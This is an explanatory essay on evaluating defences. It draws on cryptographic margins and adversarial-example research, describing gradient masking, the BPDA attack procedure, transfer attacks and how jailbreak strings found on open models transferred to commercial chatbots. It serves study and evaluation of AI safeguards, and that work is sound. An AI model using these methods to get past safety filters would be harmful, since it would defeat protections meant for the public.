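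Giving an attacker too much power can also make a test meaningless. Suppose an attacker could have a message encrypted under the secret key, and then again with the key's first bit set to zero. If the two ciphertexts match, that bit was almost certainly zero already. Repeating this for every bit reveals a 256-bit key after 256 comparisons, whatever the cipher. Related-key attacks are therefore informative only if they restrict which relations the attacker may use. Daemen and Rijmen (2012), who designed AES, assessed the 2009 attacks in *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES* by modelling exactly how an attacker gets access to the keys.

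Seventeen years later, there is still no practical break of AES-256. Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia list a 2022 attack that takes about 2^92 operations but needs more than 500,000 related keys. They note that related-key attacks can matter for hash functions built from a cipher, because the message is often used as the key, which lets an attacker choose how the keys are related. The 2009 result was a sound warning to people designing hash functions around AES-256 but mattered little to people encrypting files with it.

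### How much margin is enough?

Aumasson argues that designers have given ciphers more rounds than the evidence warrants. They sensibly start with a wide margin, but almost nobody revisits it when years of attacks make little progress. In 2019 he proposed 9 rounds instead of 10 for AES-128, 11 instead of 14 for AES-256, 10 instead of 24 for the hash function SHA-3, and 8 instead of 20 for ChaCha, another common cipher. The AES-256 proposal makes sense only if one sets aside the related-key attack on all 14 rounds.

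He would also grade attacks by whether anyone could carry them out. An attack on a 256-bit cipher that takes 2^220 operations calls for no action, one that takes 2^100 may justify changing the algorithm, and one that takes 2^80 breaks the cipher. He points out that attacks mostly improve by small amounts, despite the saying that they always get better. For example, the best attack on five rounds of AES went from 2^21.5 to 2^16.5 operations between 2018 and 2019.

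Some recent progress has been faster than that. LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices, and the best published attack on 13 of its rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. By Aumasson's standard, the earlier attack was close to the level that may justify changing an algorithm, and the new one breaks 13-round LEA outright. The full 24-round cipher remains unbroken, which supports having a margin but doesn't show how large it should be.

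In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), Aumasson still predicts that language models will break none of the established schemes. He suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it found. One of his reasons is that symmetric ciphers have no mathematical structure to exploit. This reason fits AES less well, since the July attack exploited the algebra behind its byte-replacement table. Mythos's failure is also weak evidence that the next model will fail.

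Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection without sharing a key beforehand, may be more exposed. It relies on a handful of structured mathematical problems, and the cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Those standards replace older public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods and not in AES, but the companies didn't say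 so. The best published attack on AES-128 still breaks only seven of its ten rounds, though that margin, like any other, doesn't account for attacks that people have kept secret.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AES's rounds are nearly identical, so an attack on seven of them gives some evidence about the security of eight. A chatbot's trained refusals, filters and account bans are different kinds of protection, so a jailbreak that works with one filter off can't be counted as breaking a particular fraction of the system. The closest equivalent to a round count is a filter's threshold, which testers could tighten gradually to see when their attacks stop working. But that would measure only one component, and an attack that makes a harmful request look innocent to the filter would work at almost any setting.

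Cryptographers can also agree on what counts as a break. In the indistinguishability game, the challenger knows which message the coin selected, so nobody has to judge whether the attacker won. With a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer would help a criminal, and the automatic judges that Timm and colleagues used missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks.

Measuring hardness in bits lets cryptographers extrapolate from a small target to a large one. HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard, comes in several sizes. Anthropic reports that Mythos reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest from 2^64 to 2^38, and that HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength. Red teams measure effort in hours, queries or dollars, and nobody has a formula for how many more hours an attacker would need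 to get past a larger filter. Aumasson points out, though, that cryptographers' estimates usually leave out the memory an attack needs, so an attack that looks faster than trying every key may not be faster on any real machine.

Kerckhoffs's principle is also hard to apply to an AI system, because it has no key. A model's weights are the most obvious secret to protect, but a developer can't replace them with a new random set after a leak. AI developers can still follow part of his advice by assuming that attackers know what kinds of filters they use and roughly how those filters work. The next section covers the large literature on attackers who adapt to a known defence.

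The largest difference may be that people who attack a hosted AI system have to do much of their work where the defender can see it. The oracle in a cryptographic game answers every request, and the attacker runs no risk of being detected. Outside such games, choosing plaintexts can lead to an attacker's detection, as Sun and colleagues note. But someone who has recorded an encrypted message can try keys in private for years, so a cipher has to be secure without monitoring.

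A bank card's PIN is in some ways a better comparison. It has only 10,000 possible values, about 13 bits, which is far too few for a cipher. It works because the bank blocks the card after, say, three wrong guesses, so a thief guessing at random has a 0.03% chance of success. A tester who removed the limit would find every PIN within 10,000 tries and learn almost nothing about the risk to cardholders. Account bans are weaker, because a banned attacker can often open another account, but they still penalize each failed attempt. If anyone can download the model's weights, attackers can practise in private, so it is realistic to assume unlimited queries.

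## How can changing a defence help to break the unchanged one?

In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, and later attacks have broken nearly all of them. Many of those attacks began with a changed copy of the defence. This history is largely why evaluators are expected to attack a safeguard with full knowledge of how it works.

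### Following the gradient

In most of this research, the attacker may change each colour value in an image, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most a fixed amount, such as 8. The defender then reports the robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Because this figure comes from a particular attack, it is only an upper bound on the true robustness.

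An attacker with white-box access can search with gradients. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives image x's true label y a low probability. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the update

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each colour value, and the entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then pulls back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and one gradient calculation gives a direction for all of them. An attacker without the gradient who tested the values one at a time would need more than 3,000 queries to learn the same directions.

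### When the gradient disappears

Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the classifier. Values of 45 and 46 both become 32. A very small change to the image almost never changes the rounded version, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

The classifier still has its old weakness, though. An attacker who may change values by up to 8 can raise 45 to 53. The filter rounds 45 to 32 and 53 to 64, so the classifier's input changes by 32. If the values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about a quarter of them over a rounding boundary in a given direction.

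Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist close to the image, but the gradient doesn't point towards them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) trace the masking to steps like rounding, to randomness, and to very long chains of computation in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode.

Randomness misleads an attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw, because the defence then uses another. The attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

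### Real filter forwards, pretend filter backwards

For filters like rounding, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a system. The forward pass runs the image through the filter and the classifier to get an answer. The backward pass then works back from the answer to find how much each input value affected it. BPDA uses the real filter on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass. For rounding, the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attack goes like this:

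1. Round the current image with the real filter.
2. Run the classifier on the rounded image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded values.
3. Treat this gradient as if it belonged to the unrounded image.
4. Move each unrounded value a small step in the direction the gradient gives, staying within 8 of the original.
5. Repeat from step 1, often hundreds of times.
6. Give the final image to the real defence, rounding included, and see whether it makes a mistake.

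The defended classifier is f(g(x)), where g is the filter. By the chain rule its gradient is f′(g(x)) · g′(x), and for rounding g′(x) is zero almost everywhere. Because g(x) is close to x, BPDA replaces g′(x) with 1, which leaves f′(g(x)). This gradient is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps than an ordinary one. But the small steps accumulate in the unrounded image until a pixel value crosses a rounding boundary, and the next forward pass shows the effect on the classifier.

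A tester could also use the substitute on both passes. For rounding, this means attacking the classifier with no filter. When Athalye and colleagues tried this on two other defences, the attack failed completely on one and was many times less effective on the other. The rounding example suggests why. A search without the filter counts a rise from 35 to 43 as progress, although the filter turns both values into 32.

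"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose designers claimed, without a formal proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right label for each altered image. The claims made for these two held up, but they were modest. The better-known defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

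### Leaving the filter out of the search

The image-cleaning network described earlier looked strong because its designers had removed it when they searched for attacks. Uesato and colleagues found a similar problem with PixelDefend, which uses a model of ordinary images to make each image more typical before classification. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks transferred from the undefended classifier.

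They then attacked the filter and the classifier together, using a method that doesn't need the gradient. It nudges all the colour values at random, checks whether the loss rises or falls, and averages many trials to estimate a good direction. Accuracy fell to under 10%. They attacked a faster reimplementation of PixelDefend, so the exact figures might differ for the original. However, Athalye and colleagues independently got 9% with BPDA, and it would be surprising if two such different attacks gave such similar results by chance.

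Removing part of a defence can also work very well. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It combines them by rescaling the scores and keeping only the third-highest for each label. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.8%, and a longer PGD attack reduced it to 54.0%.

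Zhang and colleagues then replaced the combining step with a simple average, attacked this altered version, and tried the resulting images on the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the defence's randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered accuracy further, to 11.3%. The transferred attack worked better than the same attack aimed directly at the defence, because the combining step had masked the gradient.

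Transfer exposed this defence but had made PixelDefend look strong. One likely reason is that a simple average does much the same job as the step it replaced, whereas a classifier without PixelDefend never receives the images that PixelDefend produces. Zhang and colleagues also compared the transferred attack with direct ones and kept the lowest accuracy they found. Because every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, trying another can only make the estimate more accurate, provided the evaluators count only successes on the original defence.

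### Checklists for adaptive attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned these lessons into a checklist. It adopts Kerckhoffs's principle, so a defence may rely on a secret only if the secret is easy to replace. It adds that an attacker must not be able to extract the secret by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. Under the checklist, evaluators should attack the defence end to end and adapt the attack to it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

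The checklist includes modified versions mainly to help find out why an attack fails. If a defence uses randomness, evaluators can fix the random numbers, check that the attack now works, and then gradually bring the randomness back. They can also remove the defensive parts and attack what remains. If the attack fails even without the defence, it is probably faulty. To check the direct attack, the checklist also recommends transferring attacks from a model as similar as possible to the defended one.

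One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack, so the white-box attack should do at least as well. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial images made for a different model reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of masking and used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding does considerably better, because the designers had trained their model against their own weak attack and it hadn't learned to resist stronger ones.

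It is also suspicious if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The checklist recommends comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeded. When Uesato and colleagues compared attacks this way on an adversarially trained model, they found that their gradient-free attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence that the model's 47% accuracy was not mainly due to masking.

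Evaluators adopted adaptive attacks quickly but often did them badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which almost nobody had done in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen with existing techniques. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own.

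They advise evaluators to keep attacks simple and aim them at the full defence, or at "a function close to" it. Evaluators should work out which parts of a complicated defence matter and target those. Evaluators should also check that a higher loss means a more successful attack, because an attack can maximise the wrong loss perfectly and still fail.

Tramèr and colleagues now seem to have overstated the need for human work when they also argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that people have to design them by hand for each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest.

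Language models can also break some defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises, but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model, the agent broke 21% of the real defences, but only 54% of the exercises. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these shares are probably higher now.

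Defences have improved much less. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and randomized smoothing among the few defences that survive adaptive attack. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which provably guarantees that small enough changes to the image won't alter the result. But the guarantee usually doesn't cover even all the changes that are too small for people to notice. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of change that weren't used in training.

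### Planting a flaw to test the attack

An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. To help tell which, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose altering the defence so that a successful attack must exist, then running the same attack on the altered version. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the original is little evidence that the original has no flaw.

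For each test image, they make many altered copies within the attacker's limits, some changed slightly and others by the maximum allowed. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to tell the heavily altered copies from the original and the lightly altered ones. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every heavily altered copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the attacker's limits and gets a different label from the original. If not, they skip the image. An attack's score is the share of images on which it finds an adversarial example, and the passing score is 0.95.

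They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had not yet been broken, so they could show whether the test predicts breaks that nobody has found yet.

For one defence, the original attack scored 0.04 on the modified version, missing 96% of the planted flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. When they froze those statistics and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0. The corrected attack cut the unmodified defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

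The other defence had a detector that rejected suspicious images, so it needed a second test. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary test by luck if the detector rarely rejects images in the altered task. The researchers therefore added a reversed test, in which the attack had to find an image that the detector would reject. The original attack failed both tests. A new attack that took account of the detector scored 0.99, and the real defence's accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

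The test passed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly but its users had given it the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its altered classifier makes no mistakes for the attack to correct. In the other, random search found more than three-quarters of the planted flaws, so a pass meant little. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every score with random search's score and planting flaws that are hard to find by chance.

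A failed test doesn't show that the defence's reported accuracy is badly wrong. Later attacks had broken all thirteen defences, yet four of those attacks also failed the test. The test is more useful for showing that an evaluation needs more work than for predicting what that work will find.

Evaluators can also look for trouble while an attack runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six automatic warnings:

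| Warning | Likely cause | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | A step such as rounding blocks it | Use BPDA |
| Tiny changes to the image make the loss jump about | Randomness or a very uneven loss | Average over many draws |
| The attack found a working image but returned a different one | A mistake in the attack's code | Keep the best image found |
| The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Too few steps, or steps too small | Search for longer or adjust the steps |
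| The image fools the stand-in but not the real defence | The stand-in leaves out part of the defence | Build a closer stand-in |
| The attack fails even with unlimited changes | The search is stuck | Change the loss |

The third problem was present in the PGD code of the four most widely used software libraries for such attacks. The fifth matters most for evaluators who work on modified systems. One defence compressed each image in the JPEG format before classifying it. Its designers removed the compression, attacked the model without it and transferred the results. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this, the defence kept 74% accuracy, and the warning appeared for 78% of the images. Accuracy fell to about 1% when they approximated the compression step with BPDA and used a stronger attack. They caution that an evaluation with no warnings may still have missed a better attack.

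Both kinds of check help with the ensemble defence described above. Its original evaluation found only 60% of planted flaws, so its designers could have known that their attack was too weak. Zhang and colleagues, who broke the defence, also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, they ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's changes from the previous result instead of from the original image, so some images had changed by ten times the permitted amount. One of the defence's designers found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data. This is an easy precaution for anyone who searches for attacks on a modified system, because the separate program can't include the modification by accident.

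### How much of this applies to language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to nudge an embedding, but the result usually matches no real token, and users can only type real tokens. This restriction acts like a very coarse rounding filter that no attacker can avoid. Attackers therefore use the gradient to choose promising replacement tokens, try them, and keep those that work best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which reports adaptive attacks on twelve language-model defences, calls gradient methods brittle because of this step from continuous numbers to tokens.

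Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used known flaws to test attacks on language models. By changing up to 30 tokens, two leading attacks made one version of LLaMA, an open-weight model, produce toxic words up to 61% of the time. They succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version trained to avoid such output. The researchers also built cases in which brute-force search had already found a working input, and the best existing attacks still failed to find one. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore little evidence that its safety training had made it robust. Models that also accept pictures were easy to attack through the pictures, where gradients work well.

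Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is much less useful for text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that people writing attacks by hand still do better than automated methods. Many of their successful attacks use role-play or long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss. It is therefore not unusual for a black-box attacker to beat a gradient search on a language model, and such a result isn't a sign of masking in any particular defence. A white-box evaluation of a chatbot also isn't automatically the harder test, and evaluators with full access still need skilled prompt writers.

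When an unlimited attack fails, that is still a useful warning that the evaluation may be flawed. The designers of circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a language model's internal processing when it begins to produce something harmful, reported high robustness even to attackers who could change the embeddings freely. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered this suspicious in light of the earlier work on images. After some adjustments, the attack's success rate rose by more than 80% compared with the original evaluation. The warning is weaker for language models than for image classifiers, because an unlimited attacker can always change a picture of a cat into one of a dog but can't get a model to reveal something it never learned.

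Image researchers could also more easily decide what to measure, because they could limit the size of a change to an image and count wrong labels. They mostly asked whether an attack exists, however long it takes to find. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. That standard suits attackers who can practise in private, but not attacks on a hosted chatbot, where extra attempts risk an account ban.

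Planted flaws don't depend on gradients, so red teams could use them too. A developer could give testers a copy of a chatbot with a deliberate gap in one of its filters, without telling them where it is. If testers miss the gap, their failure to break the real chatbot is weak evidence that it is safe. If they find it, the planted gap may still have been easier to find than a real one would be. A later section describes a similar experiment, in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams to find it.

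## When does an attack found on one model work on another?

Attackers who can't read a target's weights can still search for attacks on a surrogate model. The earliest studies of adversarial examples showed that such attacks sometimes work on the target, even when the two models have different designs and training data. Later studies have measured how often this happens, and some of their results seem to conflict.

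### What two gradients have in common

Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss at the same image. If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the target's loss rises by about δ · g_T, the sum of the products of matching entries in δ and g_T.

Suppose the change can have a total length of at most e. An attacker who knew g_T would move the full distance e along it and raise the loss by e‖g_T‖, where ‖g_T‖ is the gradient's length, or norm. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along g_S instead, so δ = e · g_S / ‖g_S‖. The target's loss then rises by about

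e · (g_S · g_T) / ‖g_S‖ = e · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and tested it.

With an attack size of e = 0.5, a target gradient of norm 2 and a cosine of 0.2, the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A direct attack of the same size raises it by 1.0, so the transferred attack would need to be five times as large to match it. A cosine of 0.2 is still fairly high, because two unrelated directions for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

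The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction affects a transferred attack. The size of the target's gradient affects direct and transferred attacks equally. A transferred attack may therefore fail because the target's gradient is small, which would also protect the target from direct attacks, or because the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction. Evaluators who can also attack the target directly can compare the two results to see which explanation is more likely.

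Most image tests limit the change to each colour value separately. The attacker then uses only the signs of g_S, which strengthens the attack where they match the signs of g_T and weakens it where they don't. If the entries with matching signs make up 60% of the sum of g_T's absolute values, the transferred attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the effect of a direct attack.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the targets while preparing attacks. The cosine, measured on unaltered images, correlated with how much of a direct attack's effect carried over. Simpler surrogates also worked better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. The researchers attribute this to a factor the formula leaves out. A complicated model's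 loss can have many small peaks that depend on its training data, and an attack that climbs one of them may do nothing to another model. They got similar results for software that detects malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any.

A transferred attack sometimes beats a direct one. The formula implies that this can't happen, since a cosine can't exceed 1, but it describes only small steps. It happened in some of the tests in which Demontis and colleagues corrupted training data instead of test images, and with the ensemble defence in the previous section, where attacking a version that used a simple average worked better than attacking the original. In both cases, the surrogate was probably smoother, which kept the search from getting stuck where it would have on the target.

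An attacker can also use a surrogate's gradient when the target has none. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient, but small changes computed on other models fooled them in the digit tests. In one tree, the choice between 8 and 9 depended on whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

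### Defended surrogates for defended targets

Much of the research on transfer used ordinary classifiers with no defence as both surrogate and target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested transfer attacks on defended models, most of which had adversarial training. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255 in 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. For most attacks, the study compared two surrogates with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially.

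Undefended surrogates did better against an undefended target, by 35.19 percentage points on average, and defended surrogates did better against defended targets, by 6.42 points. The second gap is smaller, but success rates against defended targets were also much lower. One attack, which combines several surrogates and uses the target's responses to weight them, fooled a leading defended model on 1.26% of images with only undefended surrogates and on 12.55% when defended ones were included. AutoAttack, with full access to the same model, succeeded on about 26%. An evaluator who used only undefended surrogates would have found roughly a twentieth of the failures that this direct attack found, and one who included defended surrogates would have found about half.

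These results fit the formula. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of defended targets aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even when the defended models had very different architectures.

Djilani and colleagues also found that defences can rank differently against direct attacks than against transferred ones. One defence combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It resisted AutoAttack, the direct attack, better than the other eight defended models in the comparison, but several transferred attacks worked better on it than on models with much simpler defences. They suspect that its ordinary network shared weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates.

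Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum's *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) found the same general pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Earlier benchmarks that used only undefended surrogates therefore made defended models look considerably safer than they were.

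Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and drew one surrogate at random from each. They used each surrogate to attack the other defended models and compared the results with the surrogate's rank. The correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so they concluded that a surrogate's robustness doesn't predict how well its attacks transfer. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their evidence for using a defended surrogate is much stronger than their evidence that the strength of its defence doesn't matter.

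### Should developers hide whether a model has a defence?

If attackers do better when their surrogate matches the target, a developer might want to keep the defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game. The developer chooses whether to deploy a defended model, and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate. For one attack on ImageNet, the target mislabelled these shares of images:

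| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The figures include mistakes that the targets make without any attack, on 24.22% of images for the undefended models and 28.34% for the defended ones.

If the developer announces that the model has a defence, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the developer instead secretly deploys an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the expected error rate is 36.07% with either surrogate, which is 0.34 points lower. Across nine attacks and two sets of images, secrecy lowered the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

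Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The conflict looks small. Their game also leaves out attackers who can query the target or obtain its weights, and those attackers would benefit greatly if the developer ran an undefended model a fifth of the time.

The developer could also publish the odds without losing anything. The 36.07% figure still holds if the attacker knows about the 21.53% but not which model is in use at the moment. The developer would be worse off only by announcing one fixed choice. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random draw as the key.

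### Are robust models better attackers?

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different result for undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. The main transfer experiment used eight surrogates and sixteen targets, half of them adversarially trained, and 2,000 images per surrogate. Undefended targets correctly labelled 26.58% of the images altered using adversarially trained surrogates and 32.88% of those altered using ordinary surrogates, so attacks from the adversarially trained surrogates transferred better. These attacks also transferred better to adversarially trained targets.

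| Study | Largest change to a colour value | Better surrogate for undefended targets | Better surrogate for defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues | 4 | Undefended, by 35.19 points | Defended, by 6.42 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | Undefended, by at least 49.20 points | Defended, by at least 4.61 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 | Undefended, by at least 25.05 points | Defended, by at least 1.71 points |
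| Awad and colleagues | 16 | Defended, by 6.30 points | Defended, by 34.93 points |

Researchers agree about defended targets but disagree about undefended ones, probably partly because of how much each attack is allowed to change the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a limit of 16 is too high for studying transfer, because a change that large can damage an image enough to confuse many models that share no particular weakness. At that limit, a plain PGD attack on an undefended surrogate fooled other undefended models 6.2% of the time, while the same attack on a defended surrogate of another design fooled undefended models 78.5% of the time.

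At a limit of 4, the advantage mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and tested the resulting images on an ordinary ResNet-50. Six of the seven attacks worked less well than when they were run on the ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on ordinary models of other designs.

The training differed too. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of up to 2, which is mild by current standards, whereas Djilani and colleagues say they mostly studied extremely robust models. Mild training may smooth a model's gradient while keeping it close to the gradients of ordinary models. Nobody has varied the training and the size of the change separately across these studies, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

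To explain why defended models share weaknesses, Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture affect a model's answer. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. If adversarial training teaches different models to use the same features, an attack that disrupts those features should work on many of them. A few pictures can only illustrate this explanation, but measurements by Wang and colleagues support it. They mapped the pixels each model was sensitive to and found that the maps overlapped among defended models of different designs, but hardly at all among undefended ones.

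Even so, sharing a defence didn't make every attack transfer. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, transferred PGD attacks succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images at a limit of 4, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% for direct attacks. Wang and colleagues counted only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate these rates.

Purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier, had much more in common. The researchers computed attacks through one fast purifier built from an image generator and tried them on eight others, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and slower generators. The attacks succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time. When the researchers computed attacks through a simple blurring filter instead, success against one of the strongest purifiers fell from 63.6% to 7.4%, presumably because the stronger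 purifier removed changes that had survived the blur. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker could read. The rates therefore show how much the purifiers have in common, and an attack on a product with an unknown classifier would probably do worse.

This also limits how much a developer can gain by secretly switching between defences, because switching helps only if an attack that beats one defence tends to fail against the others.

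### Do jailbreaks transfer between language models?

Most of these image attacks succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. A jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of answer, which is more like making a classifier give one chosen wrong label, and that is much harder to transfer. With a limit of 16, Wang and colleagues' strongest attack from an undefended surrogate made other undefended models give some wrong label 71.9% of the time, but the chosen one only 11.7% of the time. With a limit of 4, the rates were 14.3% and 0.3%.

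Attacks that transfer between language models first attracted wide attention in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used gradients on open-weight models to find strings of mostly meaningless text that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots, often on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. One of the open-weight models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may partly explain the difference.

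Image jailbreaks transferred much less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open models that accept both pictures and text. They could find a picture that made the attacked model comply with many harmful requests, but the same picture almost never worked on another model. The exceptions were pairs of nearly identical models, such as one model at two stages of its training.

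Wang and colleagues had more success in a narrower experiment, in which the systems shared a language model and differed only in the image encoder, the component that processes pictures. They tried to cause wrong answers to questions about a picture, rather than harmful answers. Attacks developed on an ordinary encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against adversarially trained ones. Attacks developed on one adversarially trained encoder succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. So attacks using pictures can transfer between systems that share most of their parts and have a similar defence, at least when any wrong answer counts as success.

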